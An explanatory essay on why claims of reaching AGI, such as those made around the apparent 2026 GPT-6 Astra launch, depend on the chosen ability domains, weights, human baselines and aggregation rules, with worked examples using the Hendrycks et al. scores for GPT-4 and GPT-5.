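# How domain lists and human baselines change claims about reaching general AI

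## What a claim to have reached AGI is made of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks. The name distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does only one thing. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* says that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, introduced the term in the 2000s. For a long time, few people outside a small research community used it, but several of the largest AI companies now say AGI is their goal. Whether any of them has reached it depends on which tasks count and which humans the AI is compared with. People answer those two questions very differently, so they can agree on every test score a system has earned and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

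That is roughly what happened when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model can operate browsers, spreadsheets and other desktop software directly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). He closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But he also left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

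Brockman had said more in a conversation recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". People have their own definitions, he said, and the idea is "almost this blurry thing". He predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That is partly a prediction about people, because it depends on where each person sets the threshold.

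Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, was blunter, posting on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Fox Business printed the full post in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. In it, Huang gives the number and type of chips, congratulates OpenAI and mentions 400,000 more processors on the way, but does not define AGI. He had used at least two definitions before. In March, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had been achieved, and his test was the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Fox Business attributes a different standard to Huang and Nvidia, top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests across many fields. The two tests are very different, since an AI could come first in every bar exam and medical licensing exam and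 never start a company. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a billion-dollar company built by Astra is still "a hypothetical".

### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang, as head of Nvidia, had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang obviously does, which is a reason to discount his word but isn't evidence about Astra. Marcus made a more substantial objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published on the day of the launch. Astra had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and Marcus called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, despite the benchmark's name. The ARC Prize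 Foundation, which runs the benchmark, agreed, saying that it saw "meaningful progress" but was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) quotes two Australian researchers on what would count as AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales joked that he would eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Taken as a standard, this is severe, because a single such failure would disqualify Astra. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney questioned one of OpenAI's descriptions of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans", asking: "Which humans? Smarter at what? Across which environments? Under what conditions?" She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI on the public evidence, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against, but her argument better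 supports the conclusion that nobody can tell whether it has.

The critics have some trouble with definitions too. Marcus helped develop one that sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". In the argument over Astra, though, he pointed to a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the well-educated adult standard concrete. It includes laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Most well-educated adults can laugh at the right moments, but hardly any can write such a screenplay, so a system could match a well-educated adult and still fail the list.

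Forrester, a consultancy, makes the same complaint and says that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence. It then declared that AGI had been reached, using criteria it had published in August 2025, which were learning by itself, collaborating, and building tools. Forrester deserves credit for publishing the criteria in advance, but they are very easy to meet. Its first stage of AGI requires only a system that works "within a specific domain" under close supervision, which is a strange definition of general, and Astra barely reaches that stage by Forrester's own scoring.

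Some of the evidence in circulation was about models other than Astra. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described spending three hours supervising GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, while it moved his old playlists to another music service. The same mistake can favour Astra if it is credited with a stronger model's work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra's part was to formalise and verify it.

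That last caution comes from the most systematic response, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society, a research body with its own AGI conference and journal, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a level of evidence. It then set out to compare Astra with every test that researchers have proposed. Alan Turing's imitation game requires conversation that nobody can tell from a human's, and the Lovelace Test requires a system to produce something its designers cannot explain. Others involve making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, going through university as a student, or holding down ordinary jobs. The society also lists Atari games, robotics, self-driving and the Marcus–Brundage ten. It concluded, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the proposed dimensions, and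 for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

### Four parts

Johnson's questions are a good start on what a usable claim needs. A *threshold* is a full rule for turning test results into "AGI reached" or "not reached", and it has four parts.

The *domain list* is the set of abilities, tasks or jobs on which evaluators score the system. With the domains numbered 1 to n, s_i is the system's score in domain i.

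Each domain has a *weight*, w_i, which is its share of the total. The weights add up to 1. If there are four domains and no reason to favour any of them, each w_i is 0.25.

Each domain also has a *human baseline*, b_i, the level of human performance that counts as a pass. It comes from a *reference population*, such as all adults, educated adults, or people who do the job for a living.

Last comes the *pass rule*, which combines the rest into a verdict. Three kinds come up again and again:

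- **Average:** the system passes if w_1·s_1 + … + w_n·s_n is at least w_1·b_1 + … + w_n·b_n.
- **Most:** it passes if the domains in which s_i is at least b_i carry more than half of the total weight.
- **Every domain:** it passes only if s_i is at least b_i for every i.

The average rule is *compensatory*, meaning that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. It also requires the scores to share a scale, since a sum of exam marks and hours of driving is meaningless. The every-domain rule allows no compensation and doesn't use the weights. The choice between these rules matters a great deal for current AI, which tends to have a *jagged profile*, far above human level in some domains and far below it in others. It would hardly matter for a system that was equally good at everything.

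Todd collects four of the best-known definitions, which look rather different when broken into these parts. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, grades systems by how they compare with skilled people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is the source of the well-educated adult baseline. For Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, an AI counts as AGI if it matches or beats people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do".

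| Definition | Domain list | Weights | Human baseline | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work; list unstated | Unstated | "Humans"; which ones unstated | Better at "most"; most of what, unstated |
| *Levels of AGI* | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and self-evaluation; list unstated | Unstated | Skilled adults, at a percentile that rises with the level | Share of tasks unstated |
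| Hendrycks et al. | Ten cognitive abilities | Equal, a tenth each | A well-educated adult | A total score of 100% |
| Hinton | Cognitive things that humans do; list unstated | Unstated | "Humans"; which ones unstated | "Nearly all"; exact share unstated |

Only Hendrycks and colleagues fill every cell, and even their term "well-educated" covers a lot of people. The other three definitions leave parts of the threshold unspecified, so anyone who applies them has to supply those parts, usually without mentioning it. Todd went through all four before Astra came out and found that AI met none of them. That was a reasonable judgment about the models of the time, but three of the four definitions were too incomplete for the result to be calculated.

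In OpenAI's definition, "most economically valuable work" might mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. Nurses and actuaries matter equally if the measure is occupations, but nurses matter far more if it is hours, because there are so many more of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gave the definition as performing "all" economically valuable work at least as well as humans, which changes a majority rule into an every-domain rule that is much harder to meet. Johnson objects to the domain list itself, since what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets and on what societies choose to reward, and care or ethical judgement may hardly count. TechRepublic noted that OpenAI's launch materials had no result from GDPval, the company's own benchmark of paid work, which is an awkward gap if paid work is the standard.

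A definition of AGI doesn't need a human baseline. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles them, which the term now tends to conflate. A pocket calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but can do little else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could be given almost any request. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google uses breadth as the only criterion, so he and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". If he is right, much of the dispute over Astra is about where to draw an arbitrary line.

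Some objections don't fit into the four parts. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet first. He objects to how the system acquired its abilities, so no score on any list of finished tasks would resolve his objection.

### One system, several verdicts

A human baseline can be expressed as a median, a mean or a percentile. Suppose five adults take a mathematics test and score 20, 30, 40, 70 and 95. The *median* is the middle score, 40. The *mean* is the sum divided by five, 51, which is higher than the median because of the two strong scores. A system's score of 45 is above the median but below the mean, so whether it is "better than the average person" depends on which average the speaker means. A *percentile* gives a score's position in the ranking. A score at the 90th percentile is higher than about 90%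 of the group's scores, and the median is the 50th percentile.

Suppose a system is scored out of 100 in three domains: mathematics, report writing, and projects that take several days to plan and complete. It has a jagged profile, meaning its scores vary widely between domains.

| Domain | System | Median of all adults | Median of skilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 40 | 75 |
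| Report writing | 80 | 60 | 78 |
| Multi-day projects | 40 | 70 | 90 |

The first case uses equal weights, all adults as the reference population, and the average rule. The system's mean score is (95 + 80 + 40) / 3, or 71.7, and the adults' baseline is (40 + 60 + 70) / 3, or 56.7. The system passes by 15 points, and somebody could announce AGI on that basis.

If only the pass rule changes, so that the system has to reach the baseline in every domain, the system fails because it scores 40 on projects, where the baseline is 70.

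Under the average rule, switching only the reference population to skilled workers raises the baseline to (75 + 78 + 90) / 3, or 81, and the system fails again. But under the "most" rule it passes even against skilled workers, because it beats them in two of the three domains.

Alternatively, we could keep all adults as the baseline, keep the average rule, and change only the weights, setting them by how much of people's working time each domain takes up. If projects take up 60% and the other two domains 20% each, the system gets 0.2 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 59 and the adults get 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 62. The system now fails narrowly instead of passing comfortably.

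The domain list distorts the claim most. Someone might leave out projects for an innocent reason, such as the cost of running a test that lasts several days. The system then outscores skilled workers in both remaining domains, 95 to 75 and 80 to 78. It passes against the harder baseline and under the strictest rule, even though it is worse than most adults at completing a week's work.

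## Lists of mental abilities and what they leave out

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He devised the first form of *factor analysis* to study this pattern. Later researchers found the same pattern in many other populations and extended factor analysis into a method for sorting abilities into groups. Suppose a thousand people take five tests. Their scores for vocabulary, history and proverbs are strongly correlated, and so are their scores for mazes and rotated shapes, but the correlations between the two groups of tests are much weaker. Factor analysis summarizes these correlations as two *factors*, which a psychologist might name verbal knowledge and visual processing.

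The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is the result of more than a century of such studies. It arranges mental abilities in three levels. The top level is general intelligence, or *g*, the tendency for people who score well on one test to score well on the others. A single factor of this kind typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's results on a set of tests (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). The second level consists of broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and visual processing, and the third consists of narrow ones, such as induction or scanning a picture for a detail. A standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*).

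### From sixteen abilities to ten domains

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took the domain list in *A Definition of AGI* from this theory. They left out six of the 16 broad abilities: smell, touch, awareness of one's own body, physical coordination, speed of movement and specialist knowledge. Of the remaining ten, they split one ability, which covers both storing things in long-term memory and retrieving them, and merged two abilities for mental speed, so their list also has ten domains. Newer versions of CHC theory also separate storage from retrieval.

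Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100, divided among narrower abilities. In hearing, transcribing speech earns 4 points and keeping a musical beat earns 1. The scheme describes tasks, many of them adapted from tests for people, but has no fixed exam. A human grader judges whether the system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. One working-memory task is to take a short list of numbers, add one more to the end and reverse the result. A storage task is to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

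Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
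| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, reading other minds, planning, adapting to feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall, and not making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
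| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, arithmetic, reaction times | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some accounts give GPT-5's score as 58%, the figure in the first version of the paper. The extra point comes from working memory, where a summary table lists 5 although the sub-scores add up to 4.

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but none for storing new memories. When scores are this uneven, the total depends heavily on which domains are included. GPT-5's total of 57% dates from 2025 and should not be treated as the score of a current model. In August 2026 the project website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a month later Jolakoski and colleagues were still using the GPT-5 figures to represent the state of the art. GPT-6 Astra has no official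 score on the scheme.

Two people have guessed informally how later models would score, though neither guess replaces grading those models. Todd expected GPT-5.4, running in software that lets it act as an agent, to do better than GPT-5, "especially for memory", but doubted that it would reach 100%. Adam Khoja, who worked on the scheme, is fairly optimistic about the remaining gaps. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) treats most of them as problems for ordinary research and engineering. Khoja gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028.

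### Splitting and merging

Even when all ten domains have equal weight, an ability counts for more if the list splits it into several domains. Memory has three of the ten domains, so it counts for 30% of the total. Mathematics has one and counts for 10%, although algebra, geometry and calculus could easily have been separate domains.

The effect is simple to calculate. Suppose a system's average over n equal domains is T, and in one of those domains it scores s, with both numbers as percentages. If that domain becomes k separate domains, and the system's average over the k pieces is still s, the new total is

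(n × T + (k − 1) × s) / (n + k − 1).

Splitting an ability into several raises the total if the score on that ability is above the total, and lowers it if the score is below. For example, splitting mathematics into its five branches raises GPT-5's total from 57% to (10 × 57 + 4 × 100) / 14, or about 69%, even though its answers haven't changed.

The table below shows this kind of recalculation for the published scores. Only the first row is Hendrycks and colleagues' own result. The other rows are averages calculated from their scores, with every domain weighted equally.

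| Domain list | Domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 27% | 57% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 9 | 28% | 61% |
| All three memory domains merged | 8 | 29% | 65% |
| Mathematics split into its five branches | 14 | 31% | 69% |
| Speed split into its ten tests | 19 | 28% | 44% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning only | 4 | 45% | 90% |

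GPT-5's score ranges from 44% to 69% on the same evidence, leaving aside the last row, which drops six domains. GPT-4's score hardly changes, because its mathematics, memory and speed scores are all fairly close to its overall average. So the domain boundaries matter more for GPT-5, the system people are more likely to argue about.

Merging storage with retrieval is a realistic change, unlike giving speed ten separate domains, because it restores an older CHC category that psychologists later split into two broad abilities. It would raise GPT-5's score by four points. The older version of CHC also had two speed abilities instead of one. Restoring both groupings would give GPT-5 58%, because the two changes nearly cancel out. That is reassuring about these two decisions by Hendrycks and colleagues, but the cancellation is luck and wouldn't happen for a system with different weaknesses.

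Written exams cited as proof of general intelligence measure roughly the four domains in the last row, where GPT-5 scores 90%. Someone who left out memory, vision, hearing and speed could use correct numbers to claim that GPT-5 was nine-tenths of the way to AGI.

Jolakoski and colleagues ran into the same problem while studying how relying on AI might change human thinking over time. Their model uses a single number for how capable machines are relative to people. To get it, they sorted eight of the ten domains into reasoning-like and knowledge-like groups, leaving out vision and hearing, and took GPT-5's average in each group. Their method gave a ratio of 0.543, or about 54% of the human level. Putting vision and hearing back in changed the ratio by at most 0.03. Moving memory storage and retrieval from the knowledge group to the reasoning group raised it to 0.658, and discarding those two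 domains raised it to 0.719. In their model, discarding them increases AI's influence on human thinking from 8% of its maximum to 21%.

### Can human test scores settle the list?

Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reply available, which is that they didn't choose their domains to make any particular system look good or bad. The theory is older than the technology. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, gives them credit for this, on the grounds that a proponent cannot revise the source of the domain structure. Nobody can quietly drop memory storage from CHC theory because the latest model is bad at it. (The audit overstates the separation a little. Kevin McGrew, who wrote several of the papers that set out the theory, is also one of the 33 people who signed *A Definition of AGI*.)

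The theory also has solid evidence behind it. Krakauer notes that the general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that the general factor, *g*, predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. It would be hard to make similar claims about a list of ten tasks that two people drew up.

However, factor analysis only identifies abilities that vary separately among people. It doesn't show that each one deserves a tenth of the total, or which level of the hierarchy to use. Someone could score a system on *g* alone, or on all 80-odd narrow abilities, and claim the same scientific authority. Removing touch and coordination was also a choice by Hendrycks and colleagues rather than a result of factor analysis, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. The audit similarly concludes that the adaptation of human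 tests, the weights, the conditions for memory and the way of combining results all remain discretionary.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws a different list from the same theory. Its framework for interpreting AI performance keeps only five CHC-based domains: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, plus a sensory and motor domain. It has no domain for memory. GPT-5 averages 78% across the four Hendrycks domains closest to the non-physical ones (mathematics, reasoning, vision, and reading and writing). Its overall results on the two lists therefore differ by about 20 points, without counting physical skill.

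Correlations between human abilities can mislead when applied to machines. A psychologist can test a person on a few abilities and make a reasonable guess about the rest, because in people the abilities go together. GPT-5 scored 100% in mathematics and 0% in memory storage, so a guess about its memory based on its mathematics score would have been badly wrong.

Krakauer studied how abilities correlate across AI models by treating each model as a test-taker. He had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than the 40–60% usual in people. Taken literally, this result would mean that AI has one broad ability where humans have ten or more.

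On four of the benchmarks, the main factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, after companies had begun training models to reason at length before answering. A second factor seemed to be emerging, separating long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall.

Krakauer calls these findings provisional, and the last group contained only four models. Some of the 90% probably arises because newer models are better at everything and companies train them on much the same text. An earlier analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the main factor at 66%, which is much closer to the human range. None of the five benchmarks tested hearing or long-term memory, so they couldn't have revealed those as separate abilities. Still, the results show no sign of a stable structure matching the human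 one, and the defence of the CHC list needs such a structure to apply to machines.

The other weakness is that factor analysis misses abilities that every healthy person has, because it works on differences between people. The correlation between two tests is their covariance (how far the scores vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations (how far each set of scores spreads out). If a test asks a thousand adults whether a glass bottle will probably break when it hits concrete, and they all answer correctly, the standard deviation of their scores is zero. Calculating a correlation would then mean dividing by zero, so the test cannot belong to any factor. In practice, designers of intelligence tests remove such questions because the answers don't distinguish between test-takers.

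This is fine for comparing people, but it's a serious gap in a definition of AGI, because a machine may lack something that no human lacks. Toby Walsh's trivial things that an eight-year-old can do are the kind of ability that gets left out. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have seen the danger, because they include the glass bottle question, ask whether events in a video are physically plausible, and give 4 points for not making up facts. These additions are sensible, but they come from the judgement of people who know how AI systems fail, and factor analysis can't be used to validate them. Todd suspects that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, since some missing abilities will be hard to turn into a benchmark.

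### Lists from outside intelligence testing

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models, as well as differences between people. These other sources can reveal an ability that nearly everyone has, which comparing people might miss. For example, a patient who can no longer form new memories shows that this ability exists and that a person can lose it while keeping others.

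They arrive at ten "faculties", which happens to be the same number. Eight are building blocks:

- perception, which includes reading and hearing
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech, movement and computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory, which includes knowledge of the world
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, suppressing habits and switching between tasks

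The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the building blocks.

The third list comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, have nine scales with five levels each: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Two of the scales cover acting in the physical world, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. Creativity has its own scale, whereas Burnell and colleagues decided it was too hard to isolate and covered parts of it under other faculties.

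| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A domain | Not a faculty, but a measure to take across all of them | No scale of its own |
| Hearing | A domain, plus 2 points in working memory | Part of perception | No scale of its own |
| Mathematics | A domain | Divided between reasoning and problem solving | No scale of its own |
| Attention | No domain of its own | A faculty | No scale of its own |
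| Metacognition | No domain of its own | A faculty | Shares a scale with critical thinking |
| Social cognition | 2 points for reading other minds, and some tasks elsewhere | A faculty | A scale |
| Bodily skill | Left out | Motor control, as part of generation | Two scales |

Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues list it as two sub-entries. The latter also place knowledge and literacy within broader faculties, so none of GPT-5's three strongest domains is a separate faculty. Attention and metacognition, which are not separate domains in the Hendrycks scheme, become full faculties. If the ten faculties had equal weights, a system with GPT-5's profile would probably score lower on them than on the Hendrycks scheme, but readers cannot check this from the Burnell paper, which contains three hypothetical profiles and no scores for real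 systems. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile instead of a single total, showing where a system stands in each faculty relative to a sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

The two groups disagree about how to treat speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give it 10 points because psychologists treat mental speed as an ability. Burnell and colleagues reply, in effect, that a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection, which aren't cognitive. They still think speed matters, since a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late is useless. For machines, Burnell and colleagues seem to be right, because under the Hendrycks scheme a company could raise its AGI score by installing faster chips, which doesn't seem like a gain in intelligence.

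Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundaries between their faculties could be drawn differently. They put working memory under executive functions rather than memory. They note that researchers often count the control of attention as an executive function, and sometimes the control of one's own thinking too. Knowledge of one's own abilities could be a special case of world knowledge, which belongs to memory. Someone who adopted all of these classifications could shrink attention and metacognition until neither looked like a separate faculty. Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point and a hypothesis, which is fair, but it means that the broader evidence fixes the boundaries no better than factor analysis does.

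A longer list is only useful if tests exist for what is on it. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named five of its ten faculties as having the biggest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of them. Until good tests exist, anyone who scores a system only on the available benchmarks is using a shorter list than the one they cite.

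### Tools that stand in for an ability

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one of many possible configurations and that other collections of tasks could be reasonable. They also note that their examples are in English and depend on a particular culture, and that their knowledge questions cover only some subjects. A score of 100% would mean mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree guarantees. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage, a deficit they compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile. The profile is a better guide than the total, which depends on the averaging method as well as the list. For example, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a method that penalises uneven scores and gets 24% for GPT-5.

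Hendrycks and colleagues are less willing to accept tools and other workarounds as substitutes for missing abilities. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as giving a model an enormous amount of text at once in place of long-term memory, or letting it search the web in place of reliable recall. They argue that feeding a model its entire history every time takes a lot of computation and fails when a job depends on days or weeks of accumulated context. Search can supply a fact that the model would otherwise have invented, but it doesn't give the model a memory of its own experiences. They think people who mistake a workaround for the ability will expect AGI too soon.

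Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may be impossible to separate. This approach also fits their definitions of mental faculties, which are based on what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. But they acknowledge that if a system looks up a historical event on the internet, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. To partly address this, they would give the human participants the same tools.

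Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to figures that AGI Society collected. The second score reflects Astra's ability if the preserved reasoning counts as part of Astra, and a contortion if it doesn't.

The argument against contortions is strongest where the workaround does the job badly, as with a project that runs for weeks, and weaker where it does the job well. Many of the storage tasks in the Hendrycks scheme are questions such as what was on yesterday's grocery list or what topic came up in yesterday's conversation. A chatbot could answer these by saving notes to a file and reading them back. A strict grader would give it no points because the model itself has learned nothing, but a grader who cared only about the answers might give it most of the 10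 points for storage. Full marks for storage would have raised GPT-5's total score from 57% to 67%.

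## Weights, averages and minimum requirements

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, but this lowers its total by only ten points because Hendrycks and colleagues average the ten domain scores. Some other ways of combining those scores would give it a total of zero.

Four formulas cover most of the options:

- The weighted mean is the sum of w_i·s_i, as in the average rule. With equal weights, it is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean.
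- The geometric mean multiplies all n scores together and takes the nth root.
- The harmonic mean divides n by the sum of 1/s_i, where s_i is the score in domain i.
- The minimum is the lowest score.

If a system scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, its arithmetic mean is 50, its geometric mean is 30, its harmonic mean is 18 and its minimum is 10. If it scores 50 in both, all four are 50. So a high score in one domain offsets a low score in another most under the arithmetic mean and not at all under the minimum.

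A score of zero makes the geometric mean zero however good the other scores are, and it makes the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, since 1/0 is undefined. The usual fix is to replace zeros with a small positive number, called a floor. The table applies the formulas to GPT-5's published scores and to two invented systems. The resulting averages are new calculations, not results that Hendrycks and colleagues report.

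| Formula | GPT-5 | 57% in every domain | 100% in nine domains, zero in the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 57% | 90% |
| Geometric mean, floor of 1% | 39% | 57% | 63% |
| Geometric mean, floor of one in a million | 15% | 57% | 25% |
| Harmonic mean, floor of 1% | 9% | 57% | 9% |
| Minimum | 0% | 57% | 0% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 39% or 15% depending on a floor that has nothing to do with GPT-5.

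None of this changes when Hendrycks and colleagues would call a system AGI. They require a total of 100%, and no domain score can exceed 100%, so a system must get full marks in all ten domains. Although the rule uses an average, a high score in one domain can't make up for a low score in another. This holds for any weights, as long as none of them is zero.

The choice of formula changes how far a system appears to be from general AI. This matters because people quote partial scores as progress and some set the threshold below 100%. Khoja's forecast, for example, was about a score of 95%. A system with perfect scores in nine of ten domains could reach 95% with only 50% in the tenth under the arithmetic mean, but it would need 60% under the geometric mean, 66% under the harmonic mean and 95% under the minimum.

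### Choosing the weights

Suppose each of the ten weights can be anything from 5% to 15%, as long as they add up to 100%. GPT-5's five best scores add up to 420 and its five worst to 150. Its highest possible overall score is then 0.15 × 420 + 0.05 × 150 = 70.5%, and its lowest is 0.05 × 420 + 0.15 × 150 = 43.5%. Someone could therefore describe GPT-5 as less than halfway to AGI or more than two-thirds of the way there without using a weight that looks absurd.

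The comparison with GPT-4 is much more reliable. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights can give it a lower average.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that giving all the abilities equal weight is itself a claim that they matter equally. Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that the others depend on. For example, a system that stores nothing can't build on its experience, while a slow system can still learn. Ideally, researchers would find these abilities by damaging one at a time and seeing what else got worse, but this is unethical with people and difficult with AI systems whose workings are hidden. Reynolds instead proposes using *g-loadings*, which measure how strongly each ability is related to the general factor *g* in people, plus some judgement about which abilities make others possible. The resulting example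 weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 63.9%, which is odd given that Reynolds begins the proposal by objecting that equal weights are too lenient on systems without memory. The score rises because Reynolds cuts the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, so GPT-5's zero in that domain lowers its total less.

The human data don't clearly support these numbers either. In *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling*, Hajovsky, Niileksela and colleagues (2025) combined results from 137 sets of tests and found nearly equal loadings for working memory (0.59), auditory processing (0.59) and long-term storage (0.56). Reynolds gives these three abilities weights of 12%, 8% and 7%.

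Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and recommends publishing the equal-weight score next to the reweighted one, with a gap of more than ten points taken as a sign of a jagged profile. But GPT-5's gap is only seven points, although its domain scores run from 0% to 100%, so the ten-point threshold would miss a profile that is about as jagged as possible. A bigger problem is that g-loadings come from factor analysis, which measures how scores vary together across people, so memory storage could be indispensable to every human mind and still have an unremarkable loading.

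### Fourati's curve

Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* tries to avoid choosing a single formula. It uses the *generalized mean*, a family of formulas that includes all the equally weighted ones above:

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati plots M_p for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the area under the curve, divided by its width:

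A = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

This is the average height of the curve. A system with the same score in every domain has a flat curve, so the average height equals its ordinary average. GPT-5's curve falls from 58% at its right end (Fourati used the first version of its scores) to 50% at p = 0.5 and 16% at p = 0, and is practically zero from p = −0.5 downwards. Its average height is 24%. GPT-4 has an ordinary average of 27% and an average height of 7%.

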